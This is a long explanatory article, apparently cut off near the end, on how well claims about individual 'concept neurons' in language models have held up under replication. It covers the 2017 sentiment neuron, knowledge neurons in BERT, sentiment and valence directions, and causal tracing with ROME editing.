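# The replication record of concept neurons in language models

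## What it means to say that a neuron stands for a concept

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. As it processes the text, it computes many intermediate values, some of which researchers call neurons, or units. Since 2017 a series of papers has reported that one neuron, or a small named set, represents or controls something a person would recognise as a concept: the sentiment of a review, a fact, the skill of doing a task, safety, truth, hallucination. Other researchers then test the neurons on new data or against tougher comparisons, and usually part of the claim holds up. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) describes its test of a recent claim as refining the original rather than refuting it. Which part holds up differs from case to case, and understanding the differences requires knowing what a neuron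 is and what a claim about it can assert.

### Neurons in recurrent networks and in transformers

The early claims concern recurrent networks, which process a text one character or word at a time and carry a state forward from each step to the next. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used type in the 2010s, the state includes a vector of memory cells. At step $t$ the network updates cell $j$ by

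$$c_{t,j} = f_{t,j}\,c_{t-1,j} + i_{t,j}\,g_{t,j}$$

Here $g$ is new content between −1 and 1. The gates $f$ and $i$, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value the cell keeps and how much of the new content it adds. A neuron in such a network is one cell. If $f$ stays near 1 and $i$ near 0, the cell holds its value over a long stretch of text, so it is a natural place to look for a property that changes slowly. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found cells like this in networks trained on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code. One started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks and tracked a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100 characters.

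Most later claims concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward component, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP takes the vector $x$ at a position and compares it with thousands of learned vectors $k_i$. Each comparison gives one number,

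$$h_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. This hidden value $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. (In many newer models, Gemma among them, $h_i$ is a product of two such terms, but the next step is the same.) Each neuron also has a learned output vector $v_i$. The layer multiplies every hidden value by its output vector and sums the products, plus a constant $b$:

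$$y = \sum_i h_i v_i + b$$

The layer then adds $y$ to the residual stream, a running total from which later layers take their input. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each $k_i$ as a detector for some pattern in the input and each $v_i$ as what the neuron contributes to the prediction when the pattern occurs.

Each neuron's contribution is one of many that are added together to produce the model's output. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 in all. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers of 10,240, or 348,160 in all. In the older model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the word ranked highest by the layer's combined output was not the top word for any single neuron in it. A neuron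 can therefore follow a concept closely and still have little effect on the output.

Papers use "neuron" for different kinds of unit, and a result about one kind need not hold for another. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, defines a neuron as one hidden dimension of the MLP, as does most recent work. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for any single dimension of a network's internal representation. Under that wider definition, the language model BERT has 9,984 neurons (13 layers of 768), which are coordinates of the layers' outputs, not MLP hidden values.

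### How researchers read and test neurons

To read a concept from neurons, a researcher needs a set of inputs and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) uses the example of the *for* loop in Python. Two prompts that contain such a loop also differ in their variable names, length and surrounding code, and these differences change the activation. The reading is therefore a distribution over the inputs the researcher chose, and "this neuron responds to loops" always means that it does so on average over those inputs. Hand-written templates hold every other factor fixed, though researchers usually don't say so, while passages sampled from real text hold nothing fixed.

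Nearly every study uses the idea of a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons treated as a single axis, such as 0.5 times neuron 12, plus 0.3 times neuron 90, minus 0.4 times neuron 431. A single neuron is the special case where all but one of the weights are zero. Directions matter because networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions (superposition), so a concept may have no neuron of its own.

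A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, and training a linear probe amounts to learning a direction. The same method works for quantities. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, recovered the latitude and longitude of cities left out of the probe's training.

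The usual score for a classifier, including a single neuron used as one, is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron, described by the words "largest", "biggest" and "size", with an AUROC of 1.000 for the target "size". This score measures only how well the neuron separates the positive and negative examples in the test, so what it does on other text remains unknown.

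Probes and AUROC use activations as they are, while the other tools change them. Ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average value, to show what the model loses. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports that ablating neurons selective for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and 0.5 on an English one. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of roughly 44,000 in Chinese and about 1.6 in English, on a geometric average. The paper gives only one sentence in each language, as an illustration, but the English comparison is useful because damage to the whole model would have raised both figures. Amplification multiplies the activation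 to make it larger. Cavus and colleagues, for instance, ran their model with the chosen neurons scaled by 0, 1 and 2.

A random-neuron control repeats the test on an equal number of randomly drawn neurons, ideally from the same layers. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They ranked BERT's neurons by their importance to a probe, kept the top fifth, set the rest to zero and measured how accurately the probe still labelled words. They then repeated the test with a random fifth. For parts of speech, the top neurons gave 90.16% accuracy and the random ones 28.45%. For labels that describe each word's role in the syntax of its sentence, the figures were 75.13% and 71.11%. The small gap between the syntax figures shows mainly that the information is spread widely across neurons. Without the control, the 75.13%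 might have been mistaken for evidence of a set of syntax neurons.

### Five things a neuron claim can assert

Papers often combine five assertions in one sentence, such as "we find the neurons responsible for X", and each can be false independently of the others.

| Part of the claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The neurons' activations predict the concept | An AUROC near 0.5 on examples kept out of training |
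| Selectivity | The neurons respond to the concept and to little else | Strong responses to unrelated text |
| Control | Changing the activations changes the model's behaviour in the claimed way | No effect, or an equal effect from random neurons |
| Uniqueness | Other neurons do not carry the same information equally well | Other neurons that predict the concept just as well |
| Generality | The same neurons do the same work on other data, domains or models | Failure on new data, or a different set of neurons there |

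Detection is the easiest of these to establish and implies none of the others. Take selectivity. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons and to write down any pattern that recurred. They found at least one for every neuron, which is good news for detection, but the average was 3.6 patterns per neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one can detect a concept well on a test set that happens to leave the other things out. (The probing literature also has a technical "selectivity", the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones. That quantity describes the probe and has no bearing on how narrowly a neuron responds.)

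A neuron can also detect a concept without controlling the model's output. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared three ways of ranking neurons in a multilingual version of BERT for grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Two of the rankings came from probes, and the third ordered neurons by how much their average activation differed between labels. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions, they found that the model used the neurons from the third ranking more than those from either probe, though the third ranking did not excel when the test was a probe's accuracy. They concluded that the information present in a network overlaps with the information the network uses, but is not the same.

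Uniqueness is the claim readers are most likely to assume, because naming a neuron suggests it. An invented example shows how it can be false while detection is true. Suppose a researcher looks for a weather neuron by running eight sentences through a model, four about the weather and four about other things. Neuron 3 takes the values 2.1, 1.8, 2.4 and 1.9 on the weather sentences and 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the others. Its value is higher for the weather sentence in all sixteen possible pairs of a weather sentence and another sentence, so its AUROC is 1. Neuron 7 takes the values 1.0, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0 on the weather sentences and 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.2 on the others, so its AUROC is also 1. A probe trained with a penalty that drives most weights to zero (L1 selection) will tend to keep neuron 3 and drop neuron 7, since a larger activation needs a smaller weight. The researcher then reports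 finding a weather neuron. Detection is true of neuron 3, but uniqueness is false because neuron 7 separates the sentences equally well. These activations don't establish control either, because if the later layers depend only on neuron 7, ablating neuron 3 will change nothing.

A test of generality has to compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. Antverg and Belinkov took the 100 top-ranked neurons out of 768 for grammatical number in Spanish and in French. Two random selections of that size would share about 13. With the simple ranking, the two languages shared 70, which is substantial evidence that some of the same neurons serve the same function in both. One of the two probe-based rankings, applied to the same model, rarely showed such consistency across languages. An apparent failure of generality may therefore come from the method used to select the neurons rather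 than from the network.

Neuroscience has an older form of the same problem, the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell for one's grandmother. The idea began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin (Barwich, 2019, *The Value of Failure in Science*). Later recordings from patients found very selective cells, one of which responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. But Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cite estimates that at most a million cells help represent each such concept and that each cell helps represent at most 50 to 150 concepts.

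### Four kinds of follow-up

Researchers can check a published neuron claim by repeating the same procedure on the same model and data. This catches coding errors and results that depended on a lucky run. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 machine-learning manuscripts, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% where the original authors helped and 4% where they did not answer. But even a successful repeat has every weakness of the original design, such as the lack of a random-neuron control.

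Extending the procedure to new models or data mainly tests claims of generality. Cavus and colleagues did this by applying a method for finding hallucination neurons to two models outside the original study's model family. Using a stronger baseline tests claims of control and uniqueness. A follow-up might require the chosen neurons to do better than the same number of random neurons from the same layers, rather than just better than chance. Cavus and colleagues propose a harder comparison, with other neurons whose activations closely track those of the chosen ones, but leave it to future work.

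A follow-up can also accept every measurement in the original paper but dispute what the measurements mean. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation makes a model more likely to answer "Paris". The neuron may hold a fact about France, or it may promote the names of cities wherever one would fit, and the original measurements may be consistent with both explanations. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes a scheme that separates agreement in outcome from agreement in analysis and in interpretation. Under this scheme, a second experiment may give different numbers and still support the first one's conclusion. Reinterpretation is the reverse case, in which the numbers agree but the conclusion changes.

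Terms for follow-up studies vary between fields. Pineau and colleagues use "reproducible" for the same data and the same analysis, "replicable" for new data, "robust" for a new analysis of the old data and "generalisable" for a change in both. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, so a failure must be able to lower confidence in that claim. They reject definitions based on procedure. By their standard, testing a neuron claim on a second model is a replication only if the original claim implied that the neurons, or the method for finding them, would work there. Many neuron papers leave this unstated, so the strict definition is hard to apply to them. Below, "replication" covers all four kinds of follow-up, including extensions whose failure would only show where a claim stops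 holding.

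## The sentiment neuron, 2017

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They reported that a language model trained only to predict the next character of product reviews contained one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They had wanted good features for classifying text, and came across the unit while working out why their classifier needed so few labelled examples.

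### How a classifier exposed one unit

The model was a multiplicative LSTM, an LSTM variant in which each input character can change how the old state feeds into the new one. It had a single layer of 4,096 units and read text one byte at a time, roughly one character in English. Radford and colleagues trained it for a month, in one pass over 82 million Amazon reviews without sentiment labels.

To use the trained model as a source of features, they ran a text through it and took the values of all 4,096 cells after the last character, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. Call this vector $z$. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the text is positive as $p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weights $w$ minimise

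$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, which keeps a weight at zero unless using its unit reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

This classifier reached 91.8% on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. With about a dozen labelled examples, the classifier matched some older systems trained on the full set. According to OpenAI's blog post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers noticed that the penalised classifier used surprisingly few units. When they inspected the weights, they found one unit that was highly predictive by itself.

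Radford and colleagues then tested that unit on full-length IMDB film reviews. Its final values formed two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They inferred from this 0.58-point gap that "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis" is in a single scalar.

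Their second claim was that the unit could control the sentiment of generated text. They generated reviews with the unit fixed at +1 or −1 at every step and printed a handful of samples for each setting. At +1 the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative samples also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They did not report how often the generated sentiment matched the setting, and they showed no samples with a different unit held fixed. In the blog post they nevertheless described the unit as a "direct dial" for the sentiment of generated text.

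### Retraining the model

Nvidia replicated the result by retraining the same architecture on the same reviews, and released its code as *sentiment discovery*. The L1 classifier again singled out one unit, number 1285 in Nvidia's model and number 2388 in OpenAI's. According to Nvidia's documentation, the unit rises with positive sentiment in some training runs and with negative sentiment in others. Both the unit's number and its sign are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of an LSTM cell, together with the weights that supply its new content and the weights that read it out, leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

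Nvidia's figures were less favorable to the single unit. On SST, the full classifier scored 91.27% using 107 units, while the top unit alone scored 86.71%. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, a later paper on faster training, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained the 4,096-unit model to convergence with five different batch sizes and got between 90.1% and 91.2% on SST from the full set of features. The classification result was easy to reproduce, but Nvidia's gap of four and a half points between the top unit and the full classifier is hard to reconcile with "almost all".

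### Deleting the unit

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest of Kira Systems tested the inference directly in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They trained their own copy of the model and found a strongly predictive unit, with the opposite sign to OpenAI's. Then, using OpenAI's released weights, they trained three classifiers on each of four datasets. One used all the units, one used only the sentiment unit, and one used every unit except the sentiment unit. Two of the datasets, SST and MR, consist of short film reviews from a common source. CR consists of short customer reviews, and IMDB consists of long reviews.

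| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of that size, which is too small a change to support Donnelly and Roegiest's reading that the unit can hinder a classifier. The bottom row is more informative. On IMDB the unit alone comes within a point of the full set, as Radford and colleagues had found, but it falls about three points behind on the three sets of short texts. Their 2017 inference relied on the dataset where the unit does best.

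Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each unit separately and found others that rivalled the sentiment unit. Then they drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, trained a classifier on each set, and measured its accuracy on SST. The sentiment unit alone scored in the lower tail of the distribution, below most of the random sets. By chance, only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would have included the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most sets did better.

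The random sets show that sentiment information is spread widely enough for almost any 2.4% of the units to hold a useful amount. They do not show that the sentiment unit is ordinary, because the comparison is between 100 units and one. Many units did poorly when tested alone, and a random-neuron control of equal size, a single random unit, would usually do worse than the sentiment unit.

### Why "one unit suffices" does not mean "the rest hold little"

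The error in the 2017 inference is worth going through slowly, because it does not depend on anything peculiar to this model. Write $A(S)$ for the accuracy of a classifier trained on a set of units $S$. Radford and colleagues measured two quantities on IMDB:

$$A(\text{all}) = 92.88\%, \qquad A(\text{unit}) = 92.30\%$$

The difference measures how much the other 4,095 units add to the sentiment unit, and nobody disputes that it is small. But showing that the other units hold little information about sentiment requires $A(\text{rest})$, which the comparison doesn't include.

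If the other units were nearly pure noise with respect to sentiment, $A(\text{rest})$ would be close to 50%, and adding them to the sentiment unit would improve accuracy very little. If they instead held a complete second copy of the information, $A(\text{rest})$ would be about 92%, but adding them would still improve accuracy very little because the copy adds no new information. Both cases would produce the two numbers that Radford and colleagues reported, so we can't tell from those numbers which case is true.

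To decide, one has to delete the unit and train again. On Donnelly and Roegiest's split of IMDB, $A(\text{all})$ was 92.28%, $A(\text{unit})$ was 91.46% and $A(\text{rest})$ was 91.77%. The unit alone and the rest without it each nearly matched the whole, which indicates redundancy.

An LSTM is likely to have some redundancy because, at every step, each cell's gates and new content depend on the previous outputs of all the cells. The sentiment unit's value after one character can therefore influence thousands of other cells at the next. Sentiment also correlates with other things that are useful for a review model to track, such as whether the writer is describing a refund. The L1 penalty hides this redundancy, just as it dropped the second weather neuron in the invented example.

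### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also objected that the 2017 method took its features from the state after the last character. Because a cell updates with each character, its final state may mainly reflect the end of the text. To test this, they appended the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to every test review without changing the labels.

On SST, adding "Wonderful" lowered accuracy with all the final-state features from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16%. On the customer reviews, "Terrible" had the larger effect, lowering accuracy from 91.38% to 48.01%. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and one added word lowered accuracy there by less than two points, but ten added words lowered it to 50.30% for the positive word and 53.17% for the negative. With features averaged over the whole text, accuracy on the short reviews barely changed, though it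 was lower to begin with.

These figures are for the classifier with all 4,096 units, so they do not measure the sentiment unit alone. They do limit what "the sentiment of a review" can mean here. Radford and colleagues described the unit as an online estimate of local sentiment, and they suspected that their model concentrated on the last few sentences of a long document. They did not claim that the unit summarized the writer's opinion.

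### What happened to the claim of control

The 2019 experiments are evidence against the claim that only this unit carries sentiment information, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it controls what the model writes. Donnelly and Roegiest let the language model finish reading, then removed the unit from the features they gave to a classifier. The unit was still influencing its neighbours inside the model. A retrained classifier can show where information is available, but not which copy of it the model uses to pick the next character.

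In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) counted how often generated reviews kept the sentiment of the real reviews used as starting text. Building on Nvidia's code, they had the model write 20 new reviews from each of 1,000 Amazon and 1,000 Yelp reviews. They ran the model once unchanged and once with the sentiment unit overwritten by +1 or −1 to match the original review's sentiment. A separate classifier with about 96% accuracy judged whether each new review kept that sentiment.

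On Amazon reviews, overwriting the unit raised the share with the right sentiment from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, the share fell from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error. If the unit controlled sentiment as reliably as the blog post implied, both shares should have come much closer to the judging classifier's ceiling. The test has weaknesses, though. The starting text already pushed the model toward the right sentiment, the trained model may not have been OpenAI's, and Adelani and colleagues did not try overwriting other units for comparison. The results suggest that the unit has some influence over generation in the domain the model was trained on, but that the printed samples made this influence look more dependable than it is.

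### From a unit to a direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) cited the 2017 unit as a forerunner and searched the residual stream of transformers for a sentiment direction. They used template sentences such as "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it", filled in with either positive or negative words. Five methods of fitting a direction to these sentences agreed closely in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 to any of the five. None of the directions was sparse, so no small set of coordinates represented sentiment.

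Their main causal test swaps sentiment between two inputs and leaves everything else in place. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the activations for a positive and a negative sentence at the same position, and let $d$ be the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1. The experimenter replaces $x_a$ with

$$x_a + \big((x_b - x_a)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

and lets the model continue. In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, the best direction reversed the model's prediction in 100% of the template sentences and 53.5% of phrase pairs from SST. A random direction managed 0.0% and 0.6%.

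The 53.5% needs qualifying because the method that produced the direction adjusts $d$ to maximise the swap's effect on the predictions, which is also what the test measures. Directions from the other four methods, which don't use the effect of a swap, reversed only 12% to 17% of the SST pairs. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged the danger of overfitting, but they had fitted the direction on template sentences alone, and it still worked on real reviews.

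They also removed the direction at every position and in every layer of the larger Pythia-2.8b. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), reports that accuracy fell from 100% to 62% on SST and from 100% to 57% on IMDB. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy started at 100% because they kept only reviews that the model classified correctly. Removing random directions on SST changed accuracy by less than 1%. Because the intervention takes place inside the model and the model itself gives the answer, the result is evidence, which the 2019 deletions could not provide, that the model uses the direction. It is not evidence that only this direction carries information about sentiment, because a newly trained classifier might still find sentiment in what remains.

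The model also represented sentiment outside emotional words. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, SST accuracy fell to 82%, a drop nearly half as large as when they removed it everywhere. The model had apparently summarized the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it.

It remains unsettled whether sentiment is best described as a single axis from negative to positive. Tigges and colleagues pointed out that one axis and a pair of separate directions can describe the same geometry. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, found a difference in depth that a single axis would not predict. In three small models, activations copied from a sentence with bad news had their largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers, while those copied from a sentence with good news had theirs at 53% to 66%. But the early peak may partly reflect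 the absence of congratulations, because most of the words the study counted as negative responses were neutral, such as "okay" and "noted".

### Valence axes in 2026

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, August 2026) extended the search to newer models. Radwan wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral baseline, averaged a model's activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this valence axis (valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is) separated positive from negative SST sentences with an AUROC of 0.772. A probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828.

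Radwan then removed the axis at every layer and position. Accuracy on SST fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. The difference is large. However, the study's claim that one effect lies 196 standard deviations from the random results deserves no weight, because the standard deviation comes from three random draws.

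A bigger limitation is that the accuracy was measured with a classifier trained on the unaltered activations and not refitted after the direction was removed. Such a classifier will fail if it relied on that direction, even if the model did not, and even if the same information survives elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest refitted their classifier and saw almost no loss of accuracy. The two designs test different things, and neither measures the model's own behaviour.

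In Radwan's steering experiments, adding the axis to the activations shifted the sentiment of text generated by Llama and Mistral models, with rank correlations of up to 0.45 between the amount added and the resulting sentiment. In Qwen and Gemma models, the correlation was below 0.05. Qwen3-8B, which showed the largest loss when the axis was removed, therefore belongs to a family in which the axis could be read but not used for steering. Radwan therefore does not claim that the axis is the only cause of sentiment classification.

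Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a valence direction could control something other than the tone of the text. Their models wrote passages about two zones with meaningless names and then chose between the zones. In one version, the model wrote all the text without any intervention and then reread it, so the words were identical in every condition. Berg and Kaiser added the valence direction only while the model reread the passages about one zone, and stopped before it chose. Positive interventions still made the model more likely to choose that zone and negative ones less likely, in proportion to their strength, while random directions had much smaller effects centred near zero. The result was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

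## Knowledge neurons, 2021

Facts are a harder target than sentiment, which is one property with two main values. A model that completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" must keep that answer apart from thousands of others. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, reported that about four neurons in BERT express each such fact, and that changing those neurons changes how likely the model is to give the right answer. They called these knowledge neurons. Later researchers have mostly accepted that such neurons affect the answer, but they disagree about whether the neurons store the fact.

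### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea came from Geva and colleagues, who compared an MLP layer to a key-value memory, which returns a value when the input matches its key. The pattern detector $k_i$ is the key and the output vector $v_i$ is the value. Unlike a dictionary, which would return one value, the layer returns a weighted sum of all its values.

To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by $E$, the matrix that converts the model's final internal state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and turned the scores into probabilities:

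$$p_i = \text{softmax}(v_i E)$$

They then took the text fragment that activated the neuron most and checked whether the next word was the most probable word in $p_i$. This almost never happened in the lowest ten of the 16 layers. The rate rose from layer 11 onward and reached 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random word. One neuron in layer 15 promoted the word "each", which came next in 68% of the 50 fragments that activated the neuron most. Some neurons therefore link a pattern to a continuation, but this test found the link in only a small minority.

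The example patterns in "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" concern wording and topic, such as fragments that end in "substitutes", time ranges, and descriptions of television shows. Dai and colleagues added the hypothesis that the memories hold facts about the world, which the key-value account does not require.

### From 36,864 neurons to a handful

BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and the version in this study has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into prompts with the last item left blank. Their dataset, ParaRel, has several phrasings for each relation and yielded 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, or about nine per fact.

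For each prompt they scored every neuron with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to a quantity as that quantity grows from zero to its actual value. Let $\bar h_i$ be the activation the model computes for neuron $i$ at the blank, and let $P(h)$ be the probability of the right answer when the experimenter fixes that neuron's activation at $h$. The score is

$$\text{Attr}(i) = \bar h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar h_i)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

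In practice they replaced the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

As the formula stands, the score has a simple meaning. The integrand multiplied by $\bar h_i$ is the derivative of $P(\alpha \bar h_i)$ with respect to $\alpha$, so the integral comes to

$$\text{Attr}(i) = P(\bar h_i) - P(0)$$

This is the probability that the right answer loses when the experimenter sets that one neuron to zero.

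An example with invented scores shows the remaining steps. Suppose there are ten prompts for Ireland's capital. On the first, BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, and zeroing neuron A lowers it to 0.45. Neuron A's score is 0.15, the highest for that prompt. The method keeps every neuron that scores more than 0.2 times the top score, so the cutoff is 0.03. It keeps neuron B, which scores 0.05, and drops neuron C, which scores 0.02. Repeating this for the other nine prompts produces nine more lists of neurons.

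The method then keeps only the neurons that appear on enough of the lists, initially more than 70%. A neuron that expresses the fact should appear on most lists, while one that responds to a single phrasing, for instance because of its grammar, should appear on few. If A is on nine of the ten lists, B on eight and D on three, the method keeps A and B.

Finally, Dai and colleagues raised or lowered the 70% threshold for each relation, in steps of five percentage points, until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average was 4.13. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of this adjustment, and a fact whose phrasings share few neurons can still be assigned some. For the real Ireland–Dublin fact, the procedure returned two neurons, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10.

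Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared 0.09. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same steps with the plain activation in place of the score. Facts shared 2.85 of the baseline neurons within a relation and 1.92 across relations, so these neurons were much less specific. The low overlap across relations is some of the best evidence in the paper, since it rules out the explanation that a few neurons affect every answer. The overlap within relations suggests that some of the neurons are specific to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a single fact.

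Text from the web gave similar results. The two Ireland neurons averaged an activation of 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out. They averaged −0.30 on a sentence about enjoying Dublin that mentioned both names but not the relation. Across all facts, the neurons averaged 0.485 on texts that named both items of the fact and 0.019 on texts that named only the first. Part of this difference may come from the kind of word that was missing, because the blank replaced the answer, usually a name, in the first group and a random word in the second.

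### Suppression, amplification and editing

Dai and colleagues tested whether a fact's neurons control the model's answer by setting their activations to zero and, separately, by doubling them. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing and doubling the baseline neurons lowered the probability by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively.

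These changes are relative, so a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may still be the highest of any word. The comparison is also a weaker test than it appears. The formula above gives a neuron a high score because zeroing it hurts the right answer, and Dai and colleagues describe no separate set of prompts for the suppression test. They chose the baseline neurons for being active, whether or not they had any effect. The result confirms that the scoring works and that a few neurons in BERT have a real effect on its prediction of a fact, but it provides little evidence about whether other neurons would have as large an effect.

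They also tried to edit facts by changing the neurons' output vectors. To replace an answer, they subtracted the old answer's word vector $t$ from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's word vector $t'$:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an attempt to change ten facts per relation by editing the neurons linked to each fact, leaving out neurons that many facts with that relation shared. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4% of all cases. Editing the same number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and produced the intended one in 0.0%.

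In the other case study, Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations by setting to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. For places of birth, this raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the right words, by 106.6%, while perplexity on other relations rose by 1.1%. For places of work, the figures were 141.2% and 10.1%. The damage was mostly confined to the targeted relation, but in some cases there was little knowledge to erase. Before the edit, perplexity for places of birth was already 1,450, equivalent to a typical probability of 1 in 1,450 for the right word. They presented both case studies as preliminary.

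### Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues moved the search from single neurons to whole layers. Their method, causal tracing, locates facts by comparing three runs of a model. In the first run of one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter copies in the first run's MLP outputs at one word, in a band of neighbouring layers. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those outputs carried information about the fact.

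On average, the effect was largest in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), that changes the output matrix of one MLP layer in that range. The matrix contains the output vectors of all the layer's neurons, so a ROME edit is much less local than an edit to four neurons. But ROME worked far more reliably, and many readers took its success as evidence that MLP layers store facts.

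In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between causal tracing and ROME. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is largest. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise, and then tried to predict the scores.

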